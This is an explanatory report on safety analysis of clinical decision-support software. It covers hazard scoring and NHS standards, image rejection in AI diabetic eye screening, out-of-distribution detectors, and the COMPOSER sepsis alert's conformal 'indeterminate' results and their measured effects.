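Three of these hazards are based on published evidence. Gottesman and colleagues observed the undertreatment, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* describes how a system with incomplete data on fluid losses could recommend more fluid for a visibly waterlogged patient. The missing drug name is a realistic risk because Komorowski and colleagues found over 10,000 different free-text labels for one vasopressor, norepinephrine, in the records they used for testing. The display error is invented, though the AI Clinician calculates fluid in four-hour totals.

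### Why multiplying the scores can mislead

Teams usually score each failure for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three numbers. These scores are invented, on a scale where 5 is worst:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vasopressor | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| More fluid for a waterlogged patient | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| Almost no treatment for a very ill patient | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
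| Four-hour volume given every hour | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

Undertreatment, the most severe failure, ranks third, but that rank depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The scores are ordinal, so a severity of 5 is worse than 4, but nobody has measured how much worse. If the team had labelled the worst severity 10 instead of 5, the severities would be in the same order, but the product for undertreatment would be 60 and it would rank first.

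Occurrence has the same problem. If a score of 2 means once in 10,000 recommendations and 4 means once in 100, a failure scored 4 is 100 times as common as one scored 2, but the higher score only doubles the product. Multiplying the scores can also give very different risks the same priority. A rare failure that could kill (5 × 1 × 4) and a common one that hardly matters (1 × 4 × 5) both score 20.

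A team can still use the products for a rough first sort. But it should require a safeguard for every failure that could kill, whatever its product, and replace guessed scores with measured frequencies where it can. For example, Festor and colleagues found a mean arterial pressure below 55 at 2.9% of data points, so a fault that affects only those patients would still matter every day in a busy unit. Stress tests like those for X-ray classifiers can supply other frequencies.

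The detection score also needs evidence, because a team may assume that a doctor will notice a bad recommendation when automation bias makes this less likely. Researchers have used simulators to test how doctors respond to unsafe advice.

### Hazard logs, safety cases and DCB0129

Developers can record the results of an FMEA in a hazard log, which they keep up to date for as long as the system is in use. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to log each hazard's detection, risk evaluation, mitigation and monitoring, with timestamps or version numbers that show what changed. For the missed vasopressor, the log might include who is responsible for the drug list, when it was last checked and any new labels found.

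A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Developers who write one have to match each claim to its evidence. Festor and colleagues' counts could support the claim that the retrained AI Clinician recommends four hazardous actions less often than doctors took them in one hospital's records, but not the claim that it reliably treats very low blood pressure.

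England's standard for this work, DCB0129, requires manufacturers of health software to manage clinical risks, maintain safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Under NHS guidance, developers must also present their findings to the organisation adopting the product. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires hospitals and other care providers to assess the risks of installing and using the software.

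The current version of DCB0129 is 4.2, which took effect in July 2018 and extended the standard to medical devices. NHS England still listed it as active in August 2026. A consultation on revising both standards was due to close on 11 September 2026, and NHS England said it would then publish the findings and its proposed approach.

Health bodies have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the present version of the standard, although the NHS guidance warns developers that adopters will not be able to use a product that fails to meet it. Legislation now allows a future version to be binding, including on IT suppliers. NHS England acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address the risks of machine learning. Manufacturers, care providers and safety officers in its 11 focus groups identified AI governance as a gap, and thought that monitoring after installation and enforcement of the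 standards needed strengthening.

### Hazards that developers leave off the list

Developers can follow every step of a hazard analysis and still overlook the possibility that the system predicts the wrong thing. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, in *Burying the Lead* (2025), examined ten published decision-support tools that use the text of health records. In three of them, the outcome that the model learned to predict did not match the clinical goal:

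- A tool for sending patients with back pain to the best treatment learned which treatment doctors had referred them to. The developers had no data on whether it worked.
- A tool for finding undiagnosed depression in people with cancer learned from recorded diagnoses, so patients whose depression doctors had missed counted as not depressed.
- A tool for sorting ear, nose and throat referrals by a hospital's official criteria learned from past decisions that did not always follow them.

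The developers discussed all three problems in their papers. They carried on because the data they needed did not exist or would have taken too long to prepare, and because the tools could still serve other goals, such as saving time. But their abstracts did not make the limits clear. The back-pain paper's abstract, for example, says the tool suggests "optimal treatments". Hospital staff who read only the abstract could install the tool without knowing that it had never learned which treatments were best.

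Clinicians discover other functional faults only when they try a tool. Kernahan and colleagues cite two earlier reviews, which found that users often rejected decision-support tools during implementation because the tools did not do what the users' work required. Kernahan and colleagues did not study any tool in use in a hospital themselves, and ten papers are too few to show how common either problem is. Still, developers can easily leave both kinds of fault out of a hazard list, because they may regard a known mismatch as a matter for future research and may never see how ward staff would use the recommendation.

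A hazard list should therefore start with whether the output answers the clinician's question, then cover how the software could malfunction. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists who will use the system need to help write the list and add to it during a trial in which the advice does not affect care. In England, a hospital can record what they find in its own DCB0160 assessment, but it also needs to tell the manufacturer, because other hospitals may have installed the same product.

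## Diabetic eye screening: refusing images the algorithm cannot read

Developers of software that reads photographs can easily foresee that some images will be too poor to judge. In screening for diabetic eye disease, developers have dealt with this by having the software check each image first and reject the bad ones.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is the main cause of vision loss in working-age Americans, and treatment works best when it starts early. Yet fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Screening programmes therefore put cameras in ordinary clinics, where a nurse or assistant photographs the retina and a specialist or software checks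 the image for signs of disease.

The earliest sign of diabetic eye disease is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In a blurred or dark photograph these bulges can disappear, so a diseased eye may look healthy. The quality check comes before the diagnosis because a program that searched such an image would report no disease, and the clinic would send home a patient who needed treatment.

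### The pivotal trial of IDx-DR

IDx-DR contains two algorithms. The first checks the focus, colour balance and exposure of four photographs, two of each eye, and whether they show the right part of the retina. If they fail, it reports within seconds whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. The second algorithm runs only on images that pass. It has separate detectors for microaneurysms, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines their outputs into one result for the patient, which is either "detected" or "not detected" for more-than-mild retinopathy. The more-than-mild category includes swelling at the centre of the retina.

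Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system in 2017 at ten US primary care practices. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated it after four hours of training. If the software refused the images, the operator could try again, up to three attempts. If all three failed, the operator gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and could try up to three more times. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded them without knowing the software's result. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from it.

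Of the 900 people who enrolled, 852 had a complete grading from the expert readers. The software gave a result for 819 of them (96.1%). Among those 819, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the lower quality of the clinic staff's photographs and partly to the stricter comparison, since the expert readers could see more than twice as much of the retina as the software.

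In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system in any field of medicine that it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. The manufacturer now calls it LumineticsCore (*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*) and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*).

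The authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial also excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and those who had had retinal laser treatment, injections or surgery. An image-quality check cannot enforce these limits, because a photograph of a 15-year-old's retina can be sharp enough to pass. Either clinic staff have to check that the patient is eligible, or the software has to prompt for this information before it accepts an image.

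A negative result also does not mean the eye is healthy. The expert readers saw possible signs of macular degeneration (deposits under the retina or loss of its pigment layer) in 26 patients. The software reported "not detected" for 13 of them, and for six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The developers built IDx-DR to detect only diabetic eye disease, so these results were not errors, but a patient could easily take one as an all-clear.

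### Google's system in Thai clinics

Operators in the trial had time, eye drops and repeated attempts to get a readable image. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a similar Google system in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses there had been photographing patients' eyes, making a first assessment and sending the images to an ophthalmologist. The new system could in principle give an answer while the patient was still at the clinic.

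In practice, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Its developers had trained it on high-resolution images, but the nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients as fast as they could in poor lighting. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and the internet connection sometimes failed, so the nurses could screen fewer patients in a day.

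Clinics told patients with rejected images to come back. According to Engadget, some of them could not easily take another day off work or make the journey again. Rejecting the images avoided unreliable results, but these patients had no result until someone examined their eyes again.

The share of rejected images can also understate how many patients are affected. If each patient has one photograph per eye and 20% of photographs are rejected, 36% of patients will have at least one rejected image, provided the two rejections are independent. Poor lighting tends to spoil both photographs, so the figure would probably be between 20% and 36%.

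In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, regional retina specialists checked every image after the software, and unreadable images were grounds for referral, as were eye disease and poor vision. The study analysed 7,651 people screened between December 2018 and March 2020, of whom 2,412 (31.5%) were referred. The software was 94.7% accurate for retinopathy that threatens sight. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* puts the share of rejected images in Thai screening at 8% to 39%, which is too wide a range for a clinic to predict its own rate.

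### A German hospital without retakes or eye drops

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures on refusals, although the data are from 2020 and 2021. The researchers used IDx-DR on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. To imitate a busy clinic, they gave no eye drops and did not retake images the software refused.

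The software gave a result for 555 patients (63.4%). It rejected the images of 228 (26.1%), and staff could not obtain a full set of images from the other 92 (10.5%).

The lack of retakes and eye drops probably explains most of the gap between this answer rate and the 96.1% in the US trial. Of the US patients who got a result, 65% got it at the first attempt, 12% after one or two retakes, and 24% only after drops. On first attempts alone, the trial's answer rate would have been about 62%, almost the same as in Germany. The two groups of patients differed, so the close match may be partly chance.

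The operator's skill mattered too. One medical student's refusal rate fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of 196 days. In another study, reported by MDedge, 42.5% of the photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were unreadable, compared with 14.5% in specialty clinics that used a photographer trained in eye imaging. The patients may also have differed, so training may not explain the whole difference.

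Older patients were more likely to go without a result. The average age was 61 among patients whose images the software refused, compared with 46 among those it could grade. Cataracts and small pupils, both more common in older people, made images harder to take or read. Only 32% of patients with a pupil smaller than 3 millimetres got a result.

Severe disease also made it harder to get images. Staff could not obtain a full set of images from 37% of the patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. A clinic that ignored people without results would therefore miss many of the patients who most needed treatment.

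### How refusals change the measured accuracy

Studies usually calculate sensitivity only from the patients whose images the software accepted. Suppose 100 of the people screened at a clinic have retinopathy. The software rejects the images of 20 of them and detects the disease in 72 of the other 80. Its sensitivity calculated this way would be 90%, but it has found only 72% of the people with the disease.

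What happens to the other 20 depends on whether they get an examination:

Overall sensitivity = (answer rate × sensitivity when it answers) + [(1 − answer rate) × follow-up rate]

Here the answer rate is the share of people with the disease who get a result. Among those who don't get one, the follow-up rate is the share whose disease is later found. The table compares this clinic with another where 200 people also get no result, but 40 of those 200 have the disease. It assumes that follow-up examinations never miss retinopathy.

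| Of 100 people with retinopathy | 20 rejected | 40 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the software | 72 | 54 |
| Missed by the software | 8 | 6 |
| Found in total if no rejected patient returns | 72 | 54 |
| Found in total if half return | 82 | 74 |
| Found in total if all return | 92 | 94 |

If every patient whose image is refused returns for an examination, the clinic with more refusals among the sick does slightly better, because the examination is more accurate than the software. If none of them return, that clinic does much worse. A clinic therefore needs to know its follow-up rate, as well as the software's answer rate and published sensitivity, to work out how many people its screening programme will help.

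The same calculation applies to the IDx-DR trial. The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more-than-mild retinopathy whose images it accepted. Another ten people with the disease were among the 33 it refused. If none of the ten had been examined, the software would have found 173 of 208, or 83%, below the trial's goal of 85%. If all ten had been examined, the figure would have been 88%. Hunfeld and colleagues reported that the software they studied matched the ophthalmologist's grade in 54.2% of the patients it graded, but in only 34.2% of all patients who had an examination.

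Refusing images also creates work for specialists. If the software in the invented clinic has a specificity of 90%, it flags 72 people with retinopathy and 72 without it. Also referring the 200 patients whose images it rejects raises the number of examinations from 144 to 344. Only one in ten of these additional patients has retinopathy, compared with half of those flagged.

A clinic could avoid this work by making the software answer every time. If the software detected half of the disease in the images it now rejects, the first clinic would find disease in 82 people, as many as if it refused those images and half of the rejected patients returned. Refusing would find more disease only if more than half returned. But a clinic that can't arrange follow-up shouldn't switch the check off for this reason, because a false "not detected" may also persuade a patient to skip the next appointment.

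### Detecting images that are sharp but unfamiliar

A quality check tests for faults that developers have listed, such as blur. It may accept a sharp image of something that was not in the diagnostic algorithm's training data. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to catch these images.

Like Chester, the chest X-ray prototype, software with such a detector scores each image for unfamiliarity and refuses any image whose score is beyond a threshold. Chester's score depends on how well a second network can redraw the image. In *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025), a network learns to tell the new image apart from the training images, and the score is the number of training rounds this takes. An unfamiliar image takes fewer rounds because it is easier to separate. The developer keeps the training images and the hospital keeps the patient's image, and the two exchange only the network's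 parameters.

This protects privacy, but DIsoN takes 40 seconds to four minutes per image. Four retinal photographs could take about three to 16 minutes, and a clinic with a connection like those in Thailand might wait longer.

Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, as Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*. The detector wrongly refuses the other 5%. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 images, 40 of them unfamiliar, and the detector accepts 60% of the unfamiliar ones. It refuses 48 familiar images and only 16 unfamiliar ones, so three-quarters of its refusals are mistakes, and 24 unfamiliar images still get through. A stricter threshold would catch more of those 24 but also refuse more familiar images.

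How readily the algorithm should refuse an image depends on the consequences of a refusal. A wrong refusal does little harm if the operator can retake the photograph in a minute, but it matters much more if the patient has to travel to another town.

### Easy and hard tests for these detectors

Telling retinal photographs from other kinds of image is easy. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* used 61,143 images, including skin photographs, brain scans and chest X-rays. Both a neural network and a much simpler model had an AUROC of 1.000. The simpler model correctly classified 98.5% to 99.9% of the images from datasets held back for testing, depending on the resolution, and could check an image in 31 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. It relied largely on the round shape of the retina and the dark corners of the photograph. A photograph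 of a retina with an unfamiliar disease has these features too, so this model would probably accept it.

Other researchers have tested detectors on both easy and hard cases. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) wanted to protect software that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. One danger they describe is that a hospital's image system could send the software a scan of the wrong part of the body. The table compares their results with those of the two detectors above.

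| Detector | Easier test | AUROC | Harder test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues | Cell images from unrelated medical tasks | 0.983 | Tissue with other tumours, stains or scanners | 0.690 |
| Kahya and colleagues | Tissue slides with a different type of stain | 0.9996 | Rare lung cancers, when the familiar slides show two common ones | 0.870 |
| Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan | CT scans showing kidney cancer or a healthy pancreas | above 0.99 | Chest CT scans with other conditions, such as a blood clot in the lung | above 0.93 |

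At the threshold that kept 95% of the familiar images, DIsoN accepted an average of 80.9% of the unfamiliar ones in the harder test and 5.0% in the easier test. The lung CT detector did better on its harder test partly because its developers trained it on both familiar and unfamiliar scans. It needed as few as 20 of each. A detector trained this way could learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease, so the developers also tested theirs on two kinds of scan it had not seen, from patients with COVID-19 and breast cancer. Its AUROC remained above 0.94.

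Doctors can help improve a detector after its release. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a doctor reviews up to 5% of images as they arrive. The method estimates the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar scores and selects images just on the familiar side for review, because accepting an unfamiliar image is more dangerous than rejecting a familiar one. It stores the doctor's answers and uses them to adjust the scores of later images that look similar.

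Ye and colleagues tested CHILD on diseases and tissue types absent from the training data, using two sets of skin images and two of tissue. On average, the best existing detector accepted 72.6% of the unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold, while CHILD accepted 60.3%. Most of this improvement came from two of the four datasets. On one set of tissue images, the share accepted fell from 51.3% to 22.4%, but on a set with 158 unfamiliar categories of skin disease it fell only from 75.7% to 73.7%. The feedback came from the datasets' labels rather than from doctors, so it was more consistent than a busy clinic could provide.

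These detectors do better than those in the 2020 chest X-ray experiment, in which no method significantly beat guessing on unseen diseases. However, none of the harder tests used retinal photographs. A clinic therefore has no good estimate of how often such a detector would flag an eye disease missing from the training data, and should not treat an accepted image as proof that the training data included the disease it shows.

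### What a refusal message should tell the operator

A message that says only "insufficient quality" leaves the operator to guess whether another photograph would help. The answer depends on the reason for the refusal:

| Reason for refusal | What the message should tell the operator to do |
|---|---|
| Blur, poor exposure or the wrong part of the retina | Retake the photograph, and correct the named fault |
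| Still unreadable after three attempts | Widen the pupils with drops and try again, if the clinic can do so safely |
| Still unreadable after drops, or a cataract blocks the view | Refer the patient for an eye examination |
| A sharp retinal photograph with unfamiliar features | Send it to a specialist to read by hand |
| Not a retinal photograph | Check the file and the patient's identity, then upload the right image |
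| A patient outside the authorised use | Refer the patient, because a new photograph will not help |

IDx-DR distinguishes a wrong field of view from poor image quality, and recommends pupil-dilating drops after repeated failures. In the US trial, the drops could take up to half an hour to work. They can also, very rarely, trigger a dangerous rise in eye pressure. Hunfeld and colleagues avoided them for that reason, but cite a study of 6,760 people in which only two had this reaction. Clinics that avoid the drops should expect to refer more patients, and any clinic using them needs a plan for a pressure emergency.

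Reading a poor-quality image by hand often doesn't help. In the German study, ophthalmologists could read the images of only about 40 of the 228 patients whose images the software refused. In Thailand, Beede and colleagues found that nurses' ability to assess the photographs varied, so an instruction to read an image by hand should specify who is qualified to do it.

The message also has to state that the patient has no result, because staff may otherwise read a missing finding as a negative one. A clinic can then keep the case open until someone has examined the patient. In the invented clinic, where the software rejects the images of 20 patients with retinopathy, following up all of them instead of half would find ten more people with the disease, which is more than the eight the software misses in the images it accepts.

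## COMPOSER: a sepsis alert that can withhold its prediction

If screening software refuses a blurred photograph of a retina, the operator can usually take another. When software that monitors patients through their records withholds a prediction, the remedy is not as simple, because the problem may be a blood test that nobody ordered. This software also makes a new prediction for each patient many times a day, so it can produce far more refusals.

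COMPOSER is a sepsis alert developed at the University of California San Diego (UCSD). Before it scores a patient, it tests whether the patient's data resemble a stored collection of earlier cases. If they don't, it labels the result "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* that they wanted to reduce false alarms caused by wrong entries, missing data and unfamiliar patients.

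### How COMPOSER decides whether to score a patient

COMPOSER uses 40 items from the record, including vital signs, laboratory results and age, and updates its prediction every hour. Its first part reduces the influence of old measurements. It expresses each measurement as a distance from the average, so that 0 is average, and multiplies it by a weight:

Weight = 2 × [1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α² × hours since measurement ÷ 24))]

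A new measurement has a weight of 1. Training sets α separately for each variable. If α is 1, the weight falls to 0.54 after 24 hours and 0.24 after 48, so the software treats an old result as closer to average. The developers wanted the model to account for a result's age without learning how often staff take measurements, because this frequency differs between hospitals. A small neural network then condenses the weighted data into 40 numbers.

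The second part uses conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that judge a new case by comparing it with stored ones. COMPOSER stores two sets of past examples, one septic and one non-septic, each containing *M* examples. It measures how alike two patients are by the cosine of the angle between their lists of 40 numbers, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It adds the new patient to a set and calculates how atypical each member is:

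Atypicality of a member = −(sum of its cosines with all the other members)

It then calculates a p-value for the new patient:

p = (number of stored examples at least as atypical as the new patient) ÷ *M*

COMPOSER calculates a p-value for each set, septic and non-septic, and withholds its prediction only if both values are 0.05 or lower. Suppose each set has 100 examples, and three septic and twelve non-septic examples are at least as atypical as the new patient. The p-values are then 0.03 and 0.12, and the software scores the patient because the second is above 0.05. If only four non-septic examples had been at least as atypical, both values would have been below 0.05 and the result would have been indeterminate.

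The third part, another small network, turns the 40 numbers into a risk of sepsis. A patient who resembles only the non-septic examples can still get a high risk score, because the second part determines only whether COMPOSER makes a prediction.

### Validation in San Diego and at Emory

Shashikumar and colleagues used records of 515,720 patients from UCSD and Emory University Hospital in Georgia. They trained the model on UCSD patients and kept all the Emory patients for external validation. For comparison, they trained a baseline neural network with the same number of inputs. The table gives the results at Emory.

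| | Intensive care: COMPOSER | Intensive care: baseline | Emergency department: COMPOSER | Emergency department: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.938 | 0.910 |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 67.0% | 94.7% | 82.1% |
| False alarms per 100 patient-hours | 4.3 | 29.6 | 3.8 | 17.2 |
| PPV | 24.3% | 23.0% | 13.4% | 13.0% |

COMPOSER raised 85% fewer false alarms than the baseline in intensive care and 78% fewer in the emergency department. At UCSD, it also raised 78% fewer than Epic's score in intensive care, but the two had nearly equal rates in the emergency departments (4.7 and 5.0 false alarms per 100 patient-hours).

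The PPVs are hard to reconcile with these reductions. If the baseline raised 29.6 false alarms per 100 patient-hours and had a PPV of 23%, it must also have raised about nine correct alarms. But only about three of every 100 hourly windows at Emory's intensive-care units were septic. The two measures must count alarms differently, so it is unclear how much more a nurse could trust an alert from COMPOSER than one from the baseline.

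COMPOSER processed more than six million hourly windows and labelled about 20% of the non-septic ones and 8% of the septic ones indeterminate. The rates were higher in intensive care (25% to 28% of non-septic windows and 12% to 14% of septic ones) than in emergency departments (14% to 16% of non-septic windows and 7% to 10% of septic ones).

In the median patient group, COMPOSER withheld every prediction in the septic windows of only 1.1% of septic patients. It alerted at least once for between 90% and 96% of septic patients, so most of those it missed had received at least one low score rather than only indeterminate results.

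### How much of the improvement comes from abstention?

Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the whole reduction in false alarms to the indeterminate label. Their comparison does not support this, because the baseline also lacked the weighting of measurements by age. COMPOSER's training settings also include a domain classifier, which developers typically use to make a network rely less on differences between hospitals. To isolate the effect of abstention, researchers would have to run COMPOSER with and without its second part, with everything else the same. The article's main results include no such test.

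The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many false alarms COMPOSER avoided by withholding predictions. In intensive care at Emory, it avoided about 25 of the baseline's 30 false alarms per 100 patient-hours. It withheld predictions in 25 to 28 of every 100 non-septic hours in intensive care, so withholding them could explain the whole reduction only if nearly all of those hours would otherwise have produced a false alarm. If the baseline's false alarms were spread evenly over all hours, withholding those predictions would have removed only seven or eight per 100 patient-hours. Unfamiliar data probably cause more than their share of false alarms, so the true figure may be between eight and 25.

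Withholding predictions doesn't always make the remaining ones more accurate. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) tested models that predict death from sepsis using gene activity. Withholding the least confident predictions did not consistently improve accuracy for the remaining patients. The benefit depended on whether the models' confidence remained reliable in new groups of patients. COMPOSER uses resemblance to stored examples instead of confidence, but the same concern applies, since a patient can resemble the stored examples and still be difficult to diagnose.

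### What the 0.05 cut-off guarantees

A conformal test can limit how often software wrongly refuses a familiar case. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set out the conditions. Developers train the model on some familiar cases and hold back *n* others for comparison. The standard formula is:

p = (1 + number of held-back cases at least as atypical as the new one) ÷ (*n* + 1)

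If the new case comes from the same population as the held-back ones, it is equally likely to occupy any place in the ranking. With 100 held-back cases, p is 0.05 or lower only if the new case is among the five most atypical of the 101. The probability of that is 5 in 101, or just under 5%. COMPOSER's formula leaves out the two 1s, which would raise the probability to 6 in 101 with 100 held-back cases but would make almost no difference with thousands.

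How the developers chose the stored examples matters far more. They took the examples from the training data, tried various limits on missing data and prediction error, and kept the limits that gave the best F2 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV but gives sensitivity more weight. The stored examples are therefore patients with fairly complete records whose outcomes the model already predicted well. Ordinary patients do not come from that population, so the developers cannot expect COMPOSER to refuse only 5% of them.

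If the examples had been a representative sample, COMPOSER should have withheld its prediction for fewer than about 5% of familiar patients, because it does so only when a patient fails the comparison with both sets. Yet it withheld predictions for at least 24.6% of non-septic windows in every intensive-care group. One of those groups was a random sample of the same UCSD patients who supplied the training data, so new kinds of patients can't explain the high rate there. Many indeterminate results probably mean that the patient's record is less complete or harder to classify than the selected examples. Withholding a prediction may still be sensible in such cases, but the "indeterminate" label doesn't show that the patient is unusual.

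Even with representative examples, the 5% limit holds only on average across many possible sets. Bates and colleagues warn that a developer with an unlucky set could get a much higher rate of wrong refusals. With a set of 100 held-back cases, the true rate would usually be between about 2% and 10%. They offer a stricter calculation that limits this risk, but it can make unfamiliar cases harder to detect.

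As with the image detectors, the cut-off does not limit how many unfamiliar cases the software accepts. Shashikumar and colleagues describe it as giving 95% confidence that an accepted patient conforms to the stored examples, but a p-value above 0.05 only means that the test found too little evidence to refuse. The cosine measure itself has two weaknesses:

- It depends only on the direction of a patient's 40 numbers. If all 40 doubled, the patient would look just as typical.
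- Adding up the cosines amounts to comparing each patient with the average direction of the set. A patient who closely matches a few stored examples of a rare kind of sepsis may be far from that average and count as atypical.

### When patients differ from the stored examples

Developers more often use conformal prediction to produce a set of possible answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) shows that coverage can fall far below its target after a distribution shift. The researchers aimed for 90% coverage in predicting chronic kidney disease, but got 22% to 25% when they moved the models to a different hospital database. Some models still gave a single answer for almost every patient, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong.

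The study recommends monitoring coverage, because a sharp fall signals to staff that a model is outside its valid range. The study presents this signal as immediate, but in practice it would be delayed, because a hospital can calculate coverage only after it knows which patients have the disease.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) says the guarantee can also fail when the frequency of each diagnosis changes, and advises collecting new comparison cases for each setting. COMPOSER's separate sets partly avoid this problem, because a patient's resemblance to the septic examples does not depend on how many other patients have sepsis. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians and regulators may overlook how much the guarantees depend on large comparison sets or repeated recalibration.

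A limit on harm would be more useful to a hospital than a limit on wrong refusals. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a method that limits the share of genuine intensive-care alarms that software silences. With the limit set at 5%, the software silenced 1.5% of genuine alarms. The method needs many alarms already labelled as genuine or false, and each extra policy for silencing alarms that developers consider makes it harder to certify any. At first, the method certified a policy in only one of 15 splits of the data. That rose to eight after the researchers used separate data to narrow down the candidate policies.

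The equivalent for COMPOSER would be a limit on the share of septic patients who never receive a prediction. The developers measured this share but set no limit on it.

### Deaths before and after the launch at UCSD

UCSD launched COMPOSER in its two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after. If COMPOSER's score passed a threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's record saw an alert with the main reasons for it. The nurse could answer that no infection was suspected, that treatment or tests were already under way, or that a doctor would be told immediately.

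In the five months after the launch, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital. The researchers used a statistical model of earlier trends, seasons and patient characteristics to estimate that 11.4% would have died without the alert. The difference is 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 deaths. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so it fell by only 0.8 points. More than half of the reported benefit therefore depends on the estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. Nobody could observe that rise, but it is plausible because the five months included winter, when septic patients tend to do worse.

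The study had no comparison group from the same months, because both emergency departments used the alert. Mortality fell significantly at only one hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. In *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024) suggest that patients at the other hospital, a specialist referral centre, may have had conditions that earlier treatment could not overcome. They add that staff may have changed their behaviour because they knew researchers were observing them.

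Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse told a doctor. For an 80-year-old man with typical characteristics, the researchers' model predicted 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics if the nurse told a doctor and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Earlier treatment could be how the alert saved lives. But nurses were probably more likely to call a doctor about patients who looked infected, and those patients might have been treated sooner anyway.

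The study cannot isolate the effect of abstention, because every patient after the launch had the same version of COMPOSER. The launch also came with staff training, regular feedback and a new way for nurses to message doctors. Researchers could isolate the effect of abstention by randomly assigning patients to versions with and without it. They would also need to include patients without sepsis. Boussina and colleagues studied only septic patients, so they could not measure whether fewer people received unnecessary antibiotics, one of the main benefits expected from fewer false alarms.

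### What to do with an indeterminate result

Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is "not readily obvious" how users should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low score. Neither triggered an alert at UCSD.

A full 20-bed unit produces 20 predictions an hour. If 20% were indeterminate, staff would receive four indeterminate results an hour, or 96 a day. At the rates COMPOSER had in intensive care, there would be five or more an hour. These are counts of results, not patients, so one patient with missing blood tests could account for several in a row.

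Showing each indeterminate result as an alert would cancel most of the reduction in interruptions, and staff would soon develop alert fatigue. At Emory's false-alarm rate for intensive care, a 20-bed unit would get about 0.9 false alarms an hour from COMPOSER and 5.9 from the baseline. Adding four indeterminate alerts an hour would bring COMPOSER's total to 4.9. If 3% of hourly windows are septic, and COMPOSER withholds its prediction in 8% of those and 20% of the rest, only about one of the day's indeterminate results would concern a septic window.

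Withholding the prediction avoids this, but automation bias may lead a nurse to read the missing alert as a sign of low risk. If the 1.1% figure also applied at UCSD after the launch, about 13 of the 1,152 septic patients would have had no prediction in any of their septic windows. That is far fewer than the extra alerts, but the missing alert would be misleading for those patients.

A hospital could avoid both problems by showing "no prediction" where the score normally appears, so that nurses would see it when they looked at the patient's record but would not be interrupted. When the software has a reason, such as "no white cell count in the past 24 hours", it could add it so that staff know what to do. This would require a separate check for missing data, because the p-values do not identify which measurement caused the refusal.

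Interrupting clinicians might be justified for a small share of these results. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest sorting them by how much data is missing and by whether the withheld score was high or low, with different advice for each group, such as ordering more tests. They cite an experiment in which a message about unusual cases helped people correct a model's mistakes, but it did not test hourly messages on a ward.

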